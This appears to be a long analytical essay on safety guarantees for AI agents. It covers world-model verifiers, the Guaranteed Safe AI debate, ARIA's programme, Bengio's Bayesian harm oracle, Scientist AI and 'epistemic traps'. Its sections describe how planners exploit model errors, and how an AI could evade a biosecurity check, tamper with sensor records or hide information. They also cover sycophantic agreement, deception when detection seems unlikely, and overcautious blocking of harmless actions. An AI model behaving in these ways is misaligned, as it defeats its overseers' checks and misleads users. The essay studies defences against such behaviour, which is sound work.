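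In one task, which required moving through a door in a wall, 56 per cent of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds. The success rate fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8 per cent.

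The world models' predicted results distinguished failed plans from successful ones hardly better than chance. In the door task and in one where a robot arm moved a cube, whenever Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one for the same problem, the model predicted a better result for the failed plan. These planners were trying to reach a goal, without a safety specification or a proof, but a planner that searches for plans with low predicted risk would also tend to select plans whose risk the model underestimates.

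Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped in the door task but made no difference to the failures in the cube task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues got better results by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised the final success rate in the door task from 39 to 76 per cent, though about a quarter of the plans still failed.

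*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) recommends training the model further on the situations its planner leads it into. Developers can estimate ε similarly, by testing the plans the planner selects at the search effort they intend to use. They would need a new estimate for a stronger planner. *World Action Verifier* (2026) warns against relying on the model's own uncertainty estimates instead, because they are least reliable in situations the model has rarely seen, where a check matters most.

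Another option is to require each plan to pass checks against two world models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in n² cases. Two models that each wrongly pass one unsafe plan in 10,000 would then both pass only one in 100 million, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 unsafe candidates passed would fall from 63 to 0.01 per cent. But models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes, as the predictors did in the slippery zone in the previous section.

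The total variation bound holds for whichever plan the search selects, because it uses ε, the model's largest error in any situation. But the average error is a poor guide to that maximum. If a model is exact in all but 100 of a million situations and completely wrong in those, its average error is 10⁻⁴ but ε is 1. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler one that a verifier can analyse, and points to research in which the simplification's error can be measured. If that measurement were used to approve or reject plans, it would also have to hold for plans unlike any the agent has tried.

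### The dispute over guarantees about the world

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can obtain such a bound for the systems that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used library for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. He supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

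Andrew Dickson makes a related argument, which Nora Ammann quotes and answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson expects proofs to apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain bugs, but not that the lander would reach the surface safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. Dickson also thinks that a useful proof would need unrealistically complete data about the world's initial state, and that guarantees will cover short periods at best.

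Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that the model will be imperfect. Her main reply is that a sound overapproximation is enough. For example, if the specification holds for every temperature below 50 degrees, verification does not require predicting which one will occur. A proof can also cover a range of initial states.

The formulas above support part of this reply. A simplified model can still support a guarantee about the real world if we know a limit on its error and the design leaves enough margin. Errors in the initial state also matter less than errors in the dynamics. If the model's distribution over starting states is wrong by ε₀, this adds ε₀ to the failure probability once, while an error of ε in the dynamics adds up to nε.

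But Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to the limit itself. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot's wins are good evidence that the model is useful, but they don't establish a value of ε that a proof could use.

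Ammann relies on run-time monitors and backup controllers to handle errors the model misses. She also answers the point about short periods with a design called black-box simplex. Before each step, the verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier therefore never has to predict more than a few steps ahead, and each new measurement corrects small errors before they accumulate.

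This design reduces the relevant ε, because an error matters only if it puts the system in a state from which the backup can't recover. Such errors may be much rarer than errors in general, but the chance of one still accumulates over a million steps, and the robot filters in the previous section had trouble with both detection and recovery.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general argument that good world models are possible. They worry most about scenarios in which AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires the world to be predictable enough. This is a reasonable argument against the view that the world is too chaotic to model, but it does not establish that a verifier can have a model of the required accuracy. A dangerous AI system could correct its mistakes along the way and might need to succeed only once in ten attempts, whereas a 99 per cent safety guarantee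 requires a model that holds for every plan the verifier might approve.

The two sides disagree less about scope than the titles of their contributions suggest. Ammann does not expect to verify chatbots or anything that depends on what particular individuals will do. She thinks the approach suits fields with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They disagree most sharply about biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a deliberately cautious model could make a narrower version of the problem manageable.

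### What a cautious model buys

Ammann proposes checking whether a virus can enter human cells. The verifier would model whether any protein that the virus encodes could interact with any protein on the surface of a human cell in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, it would approve the sequence. The verifier would not need to simulate a human body or predict how ill anyone would become.

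This check is a sound overapproximation of the danger if it flags every virus that can infect people, even if it also flags harmless ones. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Approval would cover only the danger represented in the model. A sequence for a toxin, or for a virus that destroys crops, could pass because neither has to enter a human cell. If the model of protein interactions missed some dangerous pairs, an AI system that designed sequences to pass the check might find them.

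A simpler example lets us calculate the trade-off. Suppose a robot drives along a straight corridor with 1 metre to spare on each side. At each step, it slips sideways by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The model sets a limit on the size of each slip but contains no probabilities, and it allows all the slips to go in the same direction. The verifier approves a plan if, under this model, the robot cannot touch a wall before it next measures its position. The table shows how the limit affects the length of the longest plan the verifier can approve and the chance that a real slip exceeds it.

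| Assumed limit on slip per step | Longest approved plan | Chance of exceeding the limit, normal distribution | Highest possible chance, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 333 steps | 1 in 370 | 11% |
| 4 mm | 250 steps | 1 in 16,000 | 6% |
| 5 mm | 200 steps | 1 in 1.7 million | 4% |
| 6 mm | 166 steps | 1 in 507 million | 3% |

If the slips follow a normal distribution, doubling the limit from 3 to 6 millimetres halves the length of the plan but makes a violation more than a million times rarer. If the designer knows only the standard deviation, the same change lowers the upper bound on the chance of a violation only from 11 to 3 per cent per step, which is still too high to guarantee 99 per cent confidence in the assumption for even one step. The benefit of a wider margin therefore depends on how rare extreme slips are, which is often what designers know least about.

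The model's one-metre error bound is very conservative if the slips are independent, because they mostly cancel out and the robot would typically be about 18 millimetres off course after 333 steps. The bound is much less conservative if a worn wheel pulls the robot 3 millimetres to the left at every step. Verification can't establish which of these will happen, so the bound has to cover the worn wheel.

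For a plan of n steps, the design can tolerate slips of up to 1,000/n millimetres. As in the formula for total variation, this is a fixed margin divided by the length of the plan. Measuring the robot's position more often makes n smaller, so the design can tolerate larger slips over the same driving distance.

If a wet floor makes the robot slip 10 millimetres to the left at every step, it hits the wall after 100 steps. All four limits in the table allow longer plans. The proofs remain correct, but they do not cover a 10-millimetre slip or show how likely one is. The probability that reality falls outside the modelled set plays the same role as ε in the footnote. Widening the set lowers this probability but does not remove the need to estimate it.

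### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally set out to build a gate of this kind. According to Ammann, the programme aimed in its first thesis, from early 2024, to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through such "gatekeepers".

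In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, had concluded that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA decided instead to expand its mathematical tools so that these models could use them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet.

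Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple, confirms in the May 2026 thesis that £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools. Ammann also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme also abandoned its hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. This weakens the case for a gate as a general defence, since a gate protects people only from AI systems whose operators choose, or are forced, to use it. The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

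The published reasons for the change do not include a finding that world models for physical systems were too inaccurate, so the change does not settle the dispute between Ammann and her critics. The thesis still includes plans to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, in some cases with a main controller, a monitor and a backup that the verifier certifies together. But starting with software postpones the hardest questions about ε, because programming languages have exact rules, unlike physical settings such as a corridor floor.

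In its thesis, ARIA expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, so it is also funding run-time monitors and tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For long plans in the physical world, one assumption people will have to examine is the error per step. An AI system might prove in minutes that a 28-hour plan is safe in the model, but it would still take 347 days of error-free testing to support an ε of 10⁻⁸.

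## A Bayesian predictor that bounds the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action of an AI system with a predictor that keeps many theories of the world, and blocking the action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm. Only one of the theories needs to be right, and nobody has to know which, whereas a verifier with a single world model needs that model to be nearly right. The designers still have to give the true theory some probability in advance, and the guarantee depends on how much they give it.

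Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members have all explained the past equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote is unsafe because the right member may be outvoted. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but a large committee will usually include someone who objects to everything. The predictor therefore excludes theories that are too implausible given the evidence.

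### How the predictor decides

Each theory starts with a prior probability. After an observation, the predictor multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives each theory's posterior probability.

The predictor ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept, and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit.

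Suppose the limit on the chance of harm is 5 per cent and there are three theories. Theory A has a posterior of 95 per cent, and the chance of harm under it is 0.1 per cent. Theory B has a posterior of 4.99 per cent, and the chance of harm under it is 2 per cent. Theory C has a posterior of 0.01 per cent, and the chance of harm under it is 60 per cent.

| Plausibility threshold α | Theories consulted | Highest probability of harm | Decision |
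|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.1% | Allow |
| 0.01 | A and B | 2% | Allow |
| 0.00001 | A, B and C | 60% | Block |

The posterior-weighted average of the three predictions is 0.2 per cent, so a predictor that used it would allow the action. That would be a serious mistake if C were true.

### Independent data and general data

The simpler of the two main results applies to independent observations from a fixed source, such as random samples from a large set of recordings. If the true theory has a positive prior, its posterior approaches 1, and from some point on it is the most probable theory. The predictor then doesn't need α. It picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true one.

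This result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Suppose a part fails in 2 per cent of trials, but a rival theory that predicts 1 per cent starts out 1,000 times as probable as the true theory. On average, it takes about 1,800 trials for the true theory to become as probable as the rival. In practice nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can tell when that point has passed.

An agent changes its behaviour as it learns, so its observations are not independent. For this general case, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If α is below δ times that prior, then with the same probability the predictor always includes the true theory in its search, and the highest probability of harm it finds is at least the true probability.

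The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) be the average over all theories, weighted by posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the average of this factor is

sum over z of p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = sum over z of m(z) ≤ 1.

W can rise after any one observation, but it does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share on which nobody can expect to make a profit. If W had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect to make money. The chance is therefore at most δ, and W reaches that level exactly when the posterior falls to δ times the prior.

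The bound holds for all steps simultaneously, however long the agent runs, whereas the model errors in the previous section grew with the length of the plan. But the risk from permitted actions still adds up as the agent takes more of them.

### How unlikely the true theory can be

With δ = 0.01 and a prior of 10⁻⁴ on the true theory, α must be below 10⁻⁶. If the prior is only 10⁻⁵, the guarantee at α = 10⁻⁶ holds with about 90 per cent probability instead of 99. If the prior is 10⁻⁶ or less, that α gives no guarantee.

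Designers who can't list every theory by hand might use a simplicity prior, which halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description. Ten extra bits in the true theory then divide the permitted α by 1,024. Tolerance can be measured in these bits. If w is the prior the designers expect the true theory to have, the description can be longer than expected by

ĥ = log₂(δw/α) bits.

With w = 10⁻⁴, δ = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁹, ĥ is about 10 bits. This measure avoids the locality that Sniedovich criticised in info-gap theory, because a theory of the right length counts no matter how much its predictions differ from the favourite's. But 10 bits is little more than one character of ordinary text. If the true theory needed an extra kilobyte, α would have to be smaller by a factor of about 10²⁴⁶⁶.

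A low α also makes the predictor consult more false theories. More evidence eliminates many of them, but not a theory that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far and adds an exception, such as "the next left turn causes an explosion". If describing the exception takes 15 bits, this theory stays about 1/32,768 as probable as the true one no matter how much data arrives. An α of 10⁻⁴ excludes the theory, but an α of 10⁻⁶ includes it, so the predictor blocks the left turn. The agent never makes the turn, so it never observes that the turn is safe.

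| Prior of the true theory | Permitted α at δ = 0.01 | Longest harmful exception that the predictor consults |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | about 20 bits |
| 10⁻⁷ (10 bits longer) | 10⁻⁹ | about 30 bits |
| 10⁻¹⁰ (20 bits longer) | 10⁻¹² | about 40 bits |

A predictor that allows for a complicated truth must therefore also give weight to every imaginary danger that is simpler to describe than the truth. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a similar idea. Its agent can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on, so in a novel situation its estimate of future reward drops and it hands control to a mentor. The expected number of handovers made for safety stays below a constant however long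 the agent runs, though the performance guarantee again depends on the prior probability given to the true environment.

Using many theories helps with one kind of error in the specification. One theory may define harm by what actually happened and another by what the sensors recorded. The two agree as long as the sensors record accurately, so the evidence can't distinguish them, and with a low enough α the predictor very probably uses both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the predictor can block the first attempt.

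### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

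With α close to 1, the predictor rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action even when the limit on harm was generous, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a predictor that simply averages the theories, with sometimes more explosions and sometimes fewer. The version designed for independent data was about as cautious as the predictor with a low α, although the game violates its assumptions.

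In a separate test without blocking, the predictor with a high α still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But most of these overestimates were for fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, the predictor usually underestimated the risk.

Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for α above that value, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00001. The game is also unusually favourable, because the true theory is certainly one of the 1,024 candidates and a computer can check them all. A realistic set of theories would require approximations, and finding the consulted set is much harder than estimating the posterior.

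### When no theory is true

If the true theory is not in the set, its prior is zero. No positive α is below δ × 0, so the theorem gives no protection.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories, which we can take to give heads probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. Each toss multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of one theory or the other. A fair coin will eventually produce 12 more tails than heads, which leaves the 60 per cent theory with a posterior of about 0.8 per cent. If heads means harm and α is 0.01, the predictor then uses only the 40 per cent theory and reports a risk of 40 per cent when the true risk is 50. Lowering α to 10⁻⁶ only delays the error until tails leads by 35. The posterior never settles, but keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

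One repair is to rely on a theory that is approximately true. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy to the truth, a measure of how badly a theory predicts on average. But a theory can predict well on average and still be badly wrong about a rare danger. Suppose one theory gives ordinary braking a 2 per cent chance of failure when the true figure is 1 per cent, but is right about ice. A second theory is right about ordinary braking but gives a 1 per cent chance of failure on ice when the true figure is 50 per cent. If ice makes up one case in 10,000, the second theory's relative entropy is about a twentieth of the first's, so the evidence favours it despite its error about ice.

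A stricter notion of approximation works better. Suppose some theory's predictions for the next observation, including whether harm occurs, are always within a total variation distance ε of the truth. By the argument in the previous section, the probability this theory gives to any event in the first n observations is within nε of the true probability. The chance that the theory's posterior falls below δ times its prior during those observations is therefore at most δ + nε. While the predictor uses the theory, the true probability of harm is at most ε above the highest probability the predictor finds. If the designers accept a 5 per cent chance of failure and δ is 0.01, they can tolerate an ε of up to 0.04/n, or 0.00004 for 1,000 observations. The guarantee no longer lasts indefinitely, and someone must establish the bound ε for every situation the agent could meet.

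A theory could instead be a set of probability distributions, like the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues. For example, a theory that allows any chance of heads between 40 and 60 per cent includes the fair coin. Bayes' rule requires a single probability for each observation, so it no longer gives a unique posterior, but the betting argument still works. A gambler bets against the set at odds that offer no expected profit under any distribution in it. If one of those distributions is true, the gambler has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. A predictor that drops a set only when the gambler reaches that multiple will therefore keep the correct set with at least 99 per cent probability.

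Like any sound overapproximation, a wide set reduces performance, since the predictor must assume a 60 per cent risk when the true risk is 50 per cent. The designers still have to choose a set that is wide enough. Bengio and colleagues hope that theories explaining only part of the evidence will remove the need for one theory that is right about everything, but they leave this to future work.

### Training a network to report honest probabilities

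The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, but a real system would estimate them with a neural network. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to produce a network whose errors are dangerous. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, contains a network called the Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data presents measurements as facts but newspaper articles only as claims that someone made. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true, and its training gives it less incentive to imitate the people who make them.

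Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail uses the average over theories rather than the estimate from the most pessimistic plausible theory, so in the example with theories A, B and C it would use 0.2 per cent.

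A dangerous Predictor is one that would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount over a whole deployment despite the guardrail. The probability that training produces one is at most

C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too, however training distributes Predictors across the bands. If R were 10⁻⁹ and a regulator permitted a probability of 10⁻⁴, the guarantee would hold for any C up to 100,000. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number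 in practice.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss the danger in 100 turns of conversation with each. If one Predictor in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends on it. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that hid this type of harm everywhere, R would be at least 10⁻⁶.

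An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. Suppose that a Predictor's errors can point in 10,000 directions, that 100 of these matter for the harm, and that the Predictor is dangerous only if at least 5 per cent of its total squared error lies in those 100. If the errors point in a random direction, the 100 directions contain 1 per cent of the squared error on average, and the formula gives a chance below 10⁻⁸⁹ of reaching 5 per cent. If the errors fall mostly in 200 directions that include the harmful 100, the average share is about half, and nearly every Predictor reaches 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if harmful errors line up with directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

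The complete case for the system rests on these main assumptions:

| Assumption | Purpose | How far it can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| At least one available causal model is correct | Accuracy | No test proposed; the argument is that language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific model |
| Statements written as facts have their intended meaning | Accuracy | Testable with paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
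| Training never rewards the effects of releasing an answer | Keeping C small | Hard to certify from behaviour, so designers should build it in |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | Small R | A search can refute it but cannot confirm it |
| Training does not favour dangerous Predictors within a band | Small C | Partly testable, by checking whether gradients and similar signals identify them |
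| The guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment if it used the exact posterior | Safety of the ideal system | Developers must check or assume it for each harm and deployment |

The last assumption is demanding because small increases in risk can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases were additive, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, and a risk of one in a million would become about 2 per cent.

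The 2026 theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the data or the theories leave out a hazard, a Predictor that reproduces the posterior perfectly does not count as dangerous, whatever it does in reality. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that it is a separate question whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The 2026 bound addresses errors in approximating the posterior, while the 2024 theorem addresses uncertainty about which theory is true. The 2026 bound therefore does not help when the true theory is outside the set.

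### Objections to the honesty argument

A system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing by changing the world. Developers can record later events and use them to train a future version, but they must not choose between versions according to what happened after deployment. This removes a direct incentive to change the world, but training might still produce a goal-seeking network by accident. To argue against that, they rely on R and C being small.

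Some predictions change what they describe, as when a published price forecast moves the market. The system treats the release of a forecast as an action and looks for a value that would still be correct once published. If several values qualify, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses among them by explicit, audited rules. These rules can favour the value for which the Predictor estimates the lowest probability of harm.

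A network might also encode information that its answers do not reveal. The design requires explanations in plain statements whose probabilities contribute to the final prediction, so a misleading explanation should usually increase the training loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since some of the information a network encodes may be impossible for it to put into words.

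They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the ideal guardrail. This result relies only on the accuracy argument and the last assumption in the table, but it does not limit the danger from a Predictor whose training stops early.

### Learning that settles on a wrong belief

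In the fair-coin example, a predictor with two wrong theories kept switching between them. An agent whose beliefs affect which observations it collects can instead settle permanently on an error. Economists call this stable outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent's beliefs are the best fit, among those it can hold, to the data its own behaviour produces, and its behaviour is the best response to those beliefs. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), many learning processes with a wrong set of models end in such an equilibrium.

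Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to an AI assistant that can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. Suppose users approve of 70 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections. The assistant assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. If it always agrees, it infers that θ is 0.7 and concludes that corrections would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. If it had started by always correcting, it would have inferred that θ is 0.1 and kept correcting.

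In this model, honesty is the only possible long-run outcome if users approve of more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements. If both rates are below half, the assistant keeps switching, because whatever it is doing looks worse than the alternative. An assistant that knew both rates would choose the behavior with the higher one.

A second model concerns deception. Successful deception has a value of 100, getting caught has a value of −100, and honesty has a value of 10, so deception has a higher expected value than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 90 per cent but the agent can't believe in any chance above 10 per cent. However often it gets caught, it estimates the value of deception at 80, when the true value is −80. If its possible beliefs range from 10 to 60 per cent, it puts the risk at 60 per cent after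 trying deception and returns to honesty. But honest behaviour gives it no evidence about the risk, so it can also come to believe the risk is below 45 per cent, and it would then deceive again. If it can't believe in any chance below 45 per cent, it is always honest.

Xu and colleagues recommend building agents with this kind of pessimism. How much error the design tolerates depends on the payoffs. If the lowest belief is 50 per cent, honesty is the better choice only if a successful deception is worth less than 120, so the design fails if the designers have underestimated that reward by more than a fifth. With a lowest belief of 90 per cent, the design would tolerate a reward nearly ten times as large as expected, but the agent would also refuse to take risks that are in fact negligible.

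The mathematics proves that such traps are possible, but there is weaker evidence that real AI systems fall into them. The first trap depends on the assistant assuming that the two approval rates add up to 1, and Xu and colleagues do not show that language models make this assumption. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes that most research in this field takes the wrong set of models as given without asking why anyone would keep it. A developer who noticed the assumption could let the assistant learn the two rates separately and make sure it tried both actions.

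Xu and colleagues tested six language models by showing each model its ten most recent choices and rewards, without changing its weights. In the test of agreement, the models behaved roughly as predicted, including switching often when both rewards were rare. A much simpler habit of repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure could produce a similar pattern.

In the deception test, "overconfident" models kept attacking even when detection was certain. But their instructions said that the risk of getting caught was below 10 per cent and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The experiment therefore shows that models can follow such instructions, but it doesn't show that training gives them fixed beliefs like these.

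Xu and colleagues also criticise Guaranteed Safe AI, arguing that a policy can pass verification in a wrong model and still be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues already accept this, and their verifier does not have to use the agent's own beliefs. Their critics' second argument is that a single check ignores what the agent learns later. This applies when the world model is itself learned from data that the agent collects. If developers retrain the model only on the outcomes of approved actions, they will have no outcomes for safe actions that were blocked, and a harmful action that was approved will correct the model only if the data reveal the harm.

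## How to report tolerance to assumption error

Tolerance is measured in bits for a Bayesian predictor, in per cent for a following distance, and in model errors per step for a long plan. The person who decides whether to deploy such a system has usually done none of these calculations and needs to know which errors the developers considered, how they measured them and when the guarantee stops applying.

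### What a safety claim should state

Developers should first state exactly what they claim, including what period the claim covers and what "safe" means. With a collision probability of 0.01 per journey, a robot that makes two journeys a day will almost certainly have a collision within a year. A car that obeys RSS can hit the car in front without being at fault, so a claim about blame tolerates different errors from a claim about collisions.

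The table lists what else they should include.

| Item | What developers should state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Each assumed value, the evidence for it and who is responsible for it | Everyone supposes that someone else has checked |
| Distance measure | How they compare errors in different quantities, and why | A change of units reverses a ranking |
| Robustness curve | The tolerance at several levels of the requirement | Someone applies a design under a limit that favours another design |
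| Separate and joint tolerances | The tolerance for each error alone and for several at once | Several small errors break a guarantee that survives each of them alone |
| Yes-or-no assumptions | Every assumption whose failure has no size | A table of percentages leaves them out |
| Tests beyond the tolerance | Where developers looked, what they found and where they did not look | Readers mistake the nearest failure for the only one |
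| Monitors | What would detect each failure, and how quickly | The warning comes too late or never comes |
| Lapse conditions | Events and dates that end the claim | People rely on the claim after the system or its surroundings have changed |

The braking limits in the car-following example came from a rule of thumb, but in a table they look as reliable as brake-test results. If developers give the evidence for each number, readers can see which ones to doubt. The owner of an assumption should be someone who can act when it starts to fail. A manufacturer can replace weak brakes on its own cars, but for brakes on other people's cars the owner can only monitor the data and revise the limit. Developers also can't get the full list of assumptions from a standard, since IEEE 2846 covers only the behaviour of other road users.

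Multiples of the error that tests typically find are a better distance measure than raw units, for the reasons given in the section on objections. If no tests exist, developers can use a percentage, as long as they say they chose it for lack of anything better.

A curve is more useful than a single number because the ranking of the two warehouse controllers reverses when the regulator changes the limit. A system may also have to meet several requirements, and Ben-Haim notes that analysts can combine the robustness functions for each. If all the requirements use the same sets U(h), the combined tolerance is the smallest of the individual ones. Suppose a robot avoids people with errors of up to 75 per cent but delivers on time only with errors of up to 30 per cent. Its tolerance for doing both is 30 per cent. Developers should still report the two curves separately, because a customer might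 accept a late parcel but not a collision.

A report should list its yes-or-no assumptions, as seL4's developers do, so that an engineer can check them against a particular machine. An entry such as "no device overwrites the kernel's memory" is useful even though nobody can attach a percentage to it.

Tests beyond the tolerance are necessary because ĥ depends only on the nearest failure. Reporting what was not tested is as important as reporting the results, because readers will otherwise assume that the design succeeds there.

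For each monitor, developers should report its delay and the errors it cannot detect, such as a mistake that all the predictors in an ensemble share. An operator should be able to check lapse conditions without repeating the analysis, so developers should write "the road is below 3 °C" rather than "conditions are unusual". The conditions should also cover changes that seem harmless, such as the larger batches of images that changed one classifier's answers.

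### The E-value in epidemiology

Epidemiologists already report a number much like ĥ. Suppose a study finds that coffee drinkers are twice as likely as others to develop a disease. Coffee may be harmless, and the difference may arise because more coffee drinkers smoke. Researchers can adjust for smoking if they measured it, but not for a cause they didn't measure. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, is the minimum strength such a cause would need to explain away the whole result. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents it as a standard way to judge how robust a finding is.

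Let a be how many times more common smoking is among coffee drinkers than among others, and let b be how many times smoking multiplies the risk. If coffee does nothing, smoking can make the coffee drinkers' risk at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

times that of other people, and it reaches this maximum when every coffee drinker smokes. The E-value is the strength at which a and b are equal and this maximum matches the observed risk ratio, RR. Solving for it gives

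E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41. If every coffee drinker smoked, 29 per cent of other people did, and smoking multiplied the risk by 3.41, coffee would appear to double the risk even if it were harmless.

Other combinations would also be enough. If smoking were 5 times as common among coffee drinkers, it would have to multiply the risk by 2.67. If it were 2.5 times as common, it would have to multiply the risk by 6. The E-value is therefore one point on a curve. Similarly, equal percentage errors in several braking assumptions are one of many combinations of errors that use up the same margin.

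The E-value takes seconds to calculate, and researchers often report one for every result. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, the analysis plan for a large survey of well-being, calls for an E-value for each reported association and another for the confidence limit closest to no effect. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues objected in 2019 that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about other causes. They also pointed out that the E-value adds no information because it is just a transformation of the risk ratio. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 both get an E-value of 3.41, even if one adjusted for twenty other causes and the other only for age.

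Applying the E-value formula mechanically can also give the wrong number. Many studies report an odds ratio, which exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common. If at least 15 per cent of people have the outcome, the tutorial advises taking the square root of the odds ratio first. An odds ratio of 4 then becomes a risk ratio of about 2, which gives an E-value of 3.41. Putting 4 straight into the formula would give 7.46.

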